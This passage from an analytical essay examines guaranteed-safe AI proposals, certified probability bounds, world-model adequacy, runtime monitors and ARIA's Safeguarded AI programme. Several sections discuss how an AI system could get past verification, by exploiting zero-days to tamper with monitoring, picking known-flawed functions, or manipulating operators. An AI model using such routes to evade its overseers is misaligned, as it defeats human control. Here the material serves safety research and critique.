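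They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates, which a predictor is unlikely to make by accident. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are structural, and neither factor has been measured. The design also lacks a completed algorithm for labeling each source text as a fact or as somebody's claim. The formula therefore doesn't currently give a number to compare with a risk threshold.

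The theorem also measures harm according to the posterior, whereas the 2024 bounds concern harm under the true theory. In the example with three theories, a perfect predictor outputs 0.028 even if C is true and the real risk is 0.9. The 2026 paper excludes such errors and deliberate misuse from its scope. It treats as a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

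## When a certified bound is too conservative for an AI safety decision

A sound bound can justify deploying a system only if the bound is at or below the risk threshold. Regulators in established industries set low thresholds. Under US and European guidance for large aeroplanes, any system failure with catastrophic effects should have an average probability of about $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour. For severe damage to a reactor core, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of $10^{-4}$ per reactor per year. Engineers mostly check designs against these figures with fault trees and data on component failures, so their results are estimates, not sound bounds.

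Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the limits for AI too, ideally through collective deliberation. A limit could be a societal risk curve, which gives the maximum yearly frequency society will tolerate for harmful events of each size. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems stay within the limit.

A threshold can also be relative. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, runs a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. Its director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This is a fair standard for a system that replaces something risky, but slack can enter it twice:

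| | True probability of harm | Certified bounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI system | 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.030 |
| Doing nothing | 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.020 |

The system lowers the risk by 0.002, but these bounds prove only that it raises the risk by at most $0.030 - 0.006 = 0.024$. A verifier that bounds the difference directly can give a tighter bound, because a storm that makes one option more dangerous usually makes the other more dangerous too.

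### Small risks over many actions

The aviation figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour already allows for risks that add up. According to the European guidance, about one serious accident used to happen per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than this. They assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, which leaves $10^{-9}$ for each.

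An AI system may take far more actions than an aeroplane has ways to fail. Suppose a verifier certifies that each action causes harm with probability at most $10^{-6}$, whatever happened before, while the true probability is $10^{-9}$. To bound the probability that at least one of $n$ actions causes harm, we can add the individual bounds to get $n \times 10^{-6}$, or multiply the chances of avoiding harm to get the slightly better bound $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$.

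| Actions | True probability of harm | Bound by adding | Bound by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99995 |

Summing a certified bound of $10^{-6}$ per action over a million actions gives 1, which is vacuous. Assuming independent failures lowers the total to 0.632, which is hardly more useful. Certifying a total risk of 0.001 requires a bound of about $10^{-9}$ per action, and in this example a bound that low cannot exceed the true failure probability by any margin.

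Thresholds for catastrophes may be stricter still. In a forum exchange with David Dalrymple (davidad), first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Joe Collman mentions a threshold of less than one catastrophic event per millennium (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*). For a system that takes a million actions a day, this is a probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ per action. By the $3/n$ rule, testing alone would need about a trillion failure-free runs to support that threshold.

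Much of the excess in the table can come from assuming the worst situation for every action. Suppose the bound of $10^{-6}$ is needed only in situations that arise once in a thousand actions, and $10^{-10}$ is enough for the rest. The total over a million actions is then about 0.0011. To use this smaller total, the verifier has to prove how rarely the dangerous situations arise, which means analysing long sequences of actions together. This is much harder than checking actions one at a time.

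### Choosing between policies by their bounds

If several policies are available, it seems natural to deploy the one with the lowest certified bound. This can pick the more dangerous policy, because some bounds are looser than others. Gracia and Lahijanian's results for the nonlinear unicycle include such a case:

| Controller computed from | Upper bound on failure | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
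| Interval MDP, 101 noise cells | 0.521 | 0.120 |
| Set-valued MDP, 37 noise cells | 0.589 | 0.087 |

The first controller has the smaller upper bound on failure probability but fails more often than the second. Bounds show which controller fails less often only when one controller's lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

The cost of a wrong choice is limited. Suppose we choose policy $A$ over policy $B$ because $U_A \le U_B$. Then

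$$p_A \le U_A \le U_B = p_B + (U_B - p_B),$$

so $A$ can be worse than $B$ by at most the slack in $B$'s bound. In the table that slack is about 0.5, so the guarantee is weak, although the actual difference is only 0.033.

With a threshold of 0.1, the verifier would reject both controllers, including the one that met the threshold in simulation. The same can happen to every useful action an AI system proposes. If harmless actions have a true risk of $10^{-8}$ and the bounds are a thousand times too high, their certified risk is $10^{-5}$, which exceeds a threshold of $10^{-6}$. The verifier then blocks all of them along with the dangerous ones, which is no safer than switching the system off.

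davidad considers an AI system that does nothing to be the most likely way for the approach to fail. Sound bounds are possible even for continuous models, in davidad's view, but they may not be tight enough. The policy then stays undeployed, which is a much safer failure than deploying a dangerous one. It isn't always harmless, though. Somebody has to balance a power grid, and if no policy has an acceptable bound, including the existing one, the verifier gives little help in choosing.

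### The argument for usable bounds

The case that a verifier could certify advanced AI rests on four premises:

1. A world model can cover everything relevant to the harm in question.
2. Where nobody can predict what people will do, the model can leave their behaviour open as nondeterminism.
3. Even if all the open choices turn out in the worst way, a useful system stays below the risk threshold.
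4. The verifier can prove a bound close enough to this worst case.

The first two make the bound hold in the real world, and the last two make it low enough to use. These goals conflict because the easiest way to make a model cover reality is to let it allow more behaviour, which raises the worst-case failure probability.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, describes an early and very ambitious version of the proposal. AI systems close to human level would help build a formal model of the world, and developers would then train and verify another AI system inside it. Kolly and Segerie call the first premise the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis and the fourth the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis. davidad gave the plan only about a 30% chance of working in time.

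### Whether the world model can be adequate

The critic Andrew Dickson, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that proofs can only be about simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He adds that applying them would also require detailed data on the world's initial state. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program.

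A model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it can be right without predicting the exact temperature or having complete initial data. It can also leave out small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players.

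Modeling the rubber as springs is useful, but nobody certified how far the springs differ from real rubber. If the model is badly wrong for one shot in a thousand, the robot loses a few points. A safety proof based on the model wouldn't cover those shots, so it couldn't support a failure probability threshold of $10^{-6}$.

The proposed remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup when they don't match. This works if the mismatch appears before the harm does and the backup still has time to act. That is plausible for a drifting temperature but less so for a released pathogen, where the first visible sign may be the harm itself.

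People also disagree about how much science the model needs. According to Kolly and Segerie, it needs to cover only quantum chemistry and larger scales. It could leave out more advanced physics, because an AI system that passed the verifier would avoid risky physics experiments. In the discussion under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objects to the word "only". Simulating a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and these simulations still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor.

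A verifier whose model is missing some science can keep its bound sound by refusing any action whose effects depend on that science. But if the model is weak in chemistry, the verifier has to refuse much of chemistry, where people would most like help from advanced AI.

### People as nondeterminism

Human behaviour raises the same problem. Suppose that an AI system running a plant causes a hazard with probability $10^{-4}$ during a year, and that an alarm then tells an operator to shut the plant down. The upper bound on an accident depends on what the model allows the operator to do:

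| Assumption about the operator | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| May do anything, including cause an accident | 1 |
| May ignore the alarm, but never causes an accident | 0.0001 |
| Never causes an accident and ignores an alarm with probability at most 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The bound in the first row requires no knowledge of people, but it makes every system look equally dangerous, including one that does nothing. Only the bound in the last row meets a threshold of $10^{-5}$, and it rests on empirical claims about operators. If those claims are wrong, the true risk may exceed the bound.

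The AI system can also make such claims stop being true. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. Similarly, an operator who has heard a thousand false alarms may ignore more than one alarm in a hundred.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. The original plan left human decisions highly uncertain in the model, in the hope that the AI system would then not interfere with them. In a reply to davidad, Wei Dai asks how this would work. Almost anything useful the system does will affect people's later decisions, so the verifier would have to allow such effects while ruling out propaganda.

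One answer is to narrow the task. davidad suggests robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. More generally, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people agreed on beforehand. Collman doubts that this is enough to call a system "guaranteed safe", because a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly.

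A fixed script makes the second premise much easier to satisfy, because researchers can study how people respond to each message. It doesn't help with a general-purpose chatbot. davidad thinks making very capable chatbots safe would first require solving the much harder problem of giving AI the right values.

### Worst cases and unknown software flaws

People disagree about how low the worst case has to be. Dickson interprets advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the approach needs only a quantified bound on the probability of failure. This is a fair correction, but attackers can make a moderate bound useless by trying repeatedly. If a system that screens DNA orders misses a dangerous one with probability 0.01, somebody who can submit a hundred dangerous orders may get at least one through with probability 0.63.

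The most serious objection to the third premise concerns ordinary computers. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asks only for a screen that reliably shows which Python program is running on a machine. An AI system could tamper with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to the people responsible for the software. Does the world model have to contain every zero-day? Does somebody have to verify all the software and hardware first? Or does the model return "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI system does something unfamiliar?

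Suppose a machine's software has 1,000 functions. One of them has a flaw that would give an attacker complete control, and the maintainers don't know which one. The AI system proposes to run a program that calls one function.

| Treatment of the flaw in the world model | Upper bound on tampering |
|---|---|
| Equally likely to be in any function, wherever the AI system's program goes | 0.001 |
| Could be in any function, with no probabilities | 1 |
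| Could be in any unverified function, and the program calls only verified ones | 0 |

The conservative model (second row) gives a bound of 1 for both a harmless program and an attack. Practically every program calls some function, so the verifier would forbid running almost any code. The bound is sound, and refinement cannot lower it because it is the model's exact worst case.

The approach in the first row avoids this by assigning a probability, but the probability is valid only if the AI system has no information about where the flaw is. An AI system that is good at finding flaws can choose the flawed function, and current systems are good at finding them. ARIA (2026) cites, among other examples, the discovery of 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Without verified software, the world model would need about as much information about flaws as the AI system has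 to tell safe programs from attacks, so being conservative would save very little work.

One of two replies from commenters on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* is to accept the refusals. During training, developers would reject and penalise any action that might exploit a zero-day, so the AI system would learn to propose simpler actions that are easier to verify. This changes what the system proposes but doesn't lower the bound for any given program, so it helps only if some useful programs already have low bounds. The commenter who explains the idea says it is a wide-open question how much one could still ask of such a system.

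The other reply is to bound actions instead of states. It is then enough to show that the action under consideration is extremely unlikely to exploit a flaw in the software, even if the software has flaws. Roger agrees that this sounds easier, but does not expect a competitive method with few enough false alarms soon. This approach also has the same problem as the first row, because "extremely unlikely" requires a probability, which is hard to justify when the system may be looking for the flaw.

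The remaining option, in the third row, is to verify the software. ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as a way to confine a system's behaviour to its specification and so eliminate entire classes of exploits. The world model then needs only the rules of the machine and the proofs, and doesn't have to recognise attacks. The AI system can supply a proof with each new program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding a flaw.

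A partial precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the US defence agency DARPA that put formally verified components on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a small operating-system core. Ammann reports that the components held up under sustained attack by expert testers. But the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with its size, and Roger's question about whether verified computers can be nearly as cheap as ordinary ones still matters. Proofs about software also don't cover flaws in the hardware or people who give away their passwords.

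The objection therefore succeeds against a conservative model of ordinary software, but weakens as verified software replaces it. Roger calls computers the easy case. People have no equivalent of verified functions, and it is unclear how anyone would begin to prove that a given sentence won't persuade them of something in a way they would have rejected beforehand.

### Finding a tight enough proof

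Even if the worst case is below the threshold, the verifier still has to prove it. Kolly and Segerie are somewhat encouraged by progress in neural network verification, where the best methods went from handling about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But such proofs usually cover a network's outputs over a range of inputs and don't model what happens afterwards in the world. For AI agents that act over many steps, they found that verification worked only in simple environments.

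davidad doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well either, and sees a trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bound. The hope is that powerful AI will guide the search for proofs, and that the proofs can combine different kinds of argument instead of relying on a single coarse grid. According to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the AI would affect only the cost of the computation and not its correctness. A bad suggestion wastes time, but a correct proof checker won't accept a false proof.

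One reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* finds it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory by following the plan, and recommends minimal prototypes to test the main disagreements. Another reviewer likes the plan but gives the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. ARIA later invited proposals for prototypes in simple environments such as Atari games.

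Shorter horizons make the proof easier. Dickson considers guarantees over short periods the best we can hope for, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that even these could be valuable. Operators could deploy a system for a limited time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs alongside a simple backup. The verifier only checks, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety, instead of proving that the advanced controller is safe forever.

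If a verifier approves a system daily and each approval allows a failure risk of $10^{-5}$, the bound on total risk after ten years is about 0.036. If each approval proves that recovery is certain, no risk accumulates within the model. That proof needs a backup that works from a known set of states. Engineers can provide one for an aircraft or a chemical plant, but it isn't obvious what the backup would be for an AI system that does research or gives advice.

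### What better AI provers change

AI has become much better at proving theorems since these debates began, which bears mainly on the fourth premise. For the random walk from the section on continuous states, the best quadratic barrier the search program found gave a bound of 0.999, while $x^2$ gives 0.1625. A better prover would find $x^2$ or a better barrier. It could also use a different form of proof, such as one whose barrier depends on the number of steps left. A good enough prover could bring the bound very close to the true value of 0.0116.

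Now suppose the analyst knows only that the standard deviation of the noise is between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, the walk has a probability of about 0.2 of failing within ten steps. No prover, however capable, can certify this model for a threshold of 0.05, because some of the systems the model allows have a failure probability above that threshold. Measuring the noise more precisely would help.

The same distinction applies to the zero-day objection. Better provers can verify more functions, which changes the model, but they don't lower the bound of 1 for a model in which every function is suspect. This improvement depends on having a precise specification of what each function should do. Programmers can usually write one for software, but specifying the effects of a new molecule on the body first requires biological research.

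AI can also help build the world model by drafting it and analysing data, but a proof checker can't catch errors in the model. If an AI system leaves out a dangerous reaction, every proof about the model remains valid. Ammann notes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. How much AI can contribute therefore depends partly on how reliable and well aligned it is.

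### The current state of ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, the largest organised attempt to put these ideas into practice, has moved away from its original test. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In April 2025, nine teams were starting work on applications with quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

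That November, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose. The programme's leadership explained in an interview that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the needed abilities (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but allowed the existing ones to finish. ARIA explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and that the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false. Ammann, who succeeded davidad as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's new thesis, from May 2026, prioritises making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

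ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the projects run in eight-week sprints so that their goals can keep up with the technology. The programme ends in 2027.

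This is a sensible place to use better provers, and it is directly relevant to the zero-day objection. We learn less from it about bounds on the probability of harm, because most of the proofs are yes-or-no statements that a program meets its specification. The programme's theoretical work still includes probabilities, continuous states and choices without probabilities. One of the earlier teams studies pharmaceutical supply chains and has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models. It is now working with industrial partners to test possible uses.

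HACMS, the programme's main example of formal methods that worked on real systems, also relied on proofs of correctness and had no certified probability of harm for the helicopter as a whole. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also cites current or near-future uses in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. For advanced AI, Ammann still lists concrete, deployed systems with quantitative guarantees among the programme's hoped-for results.
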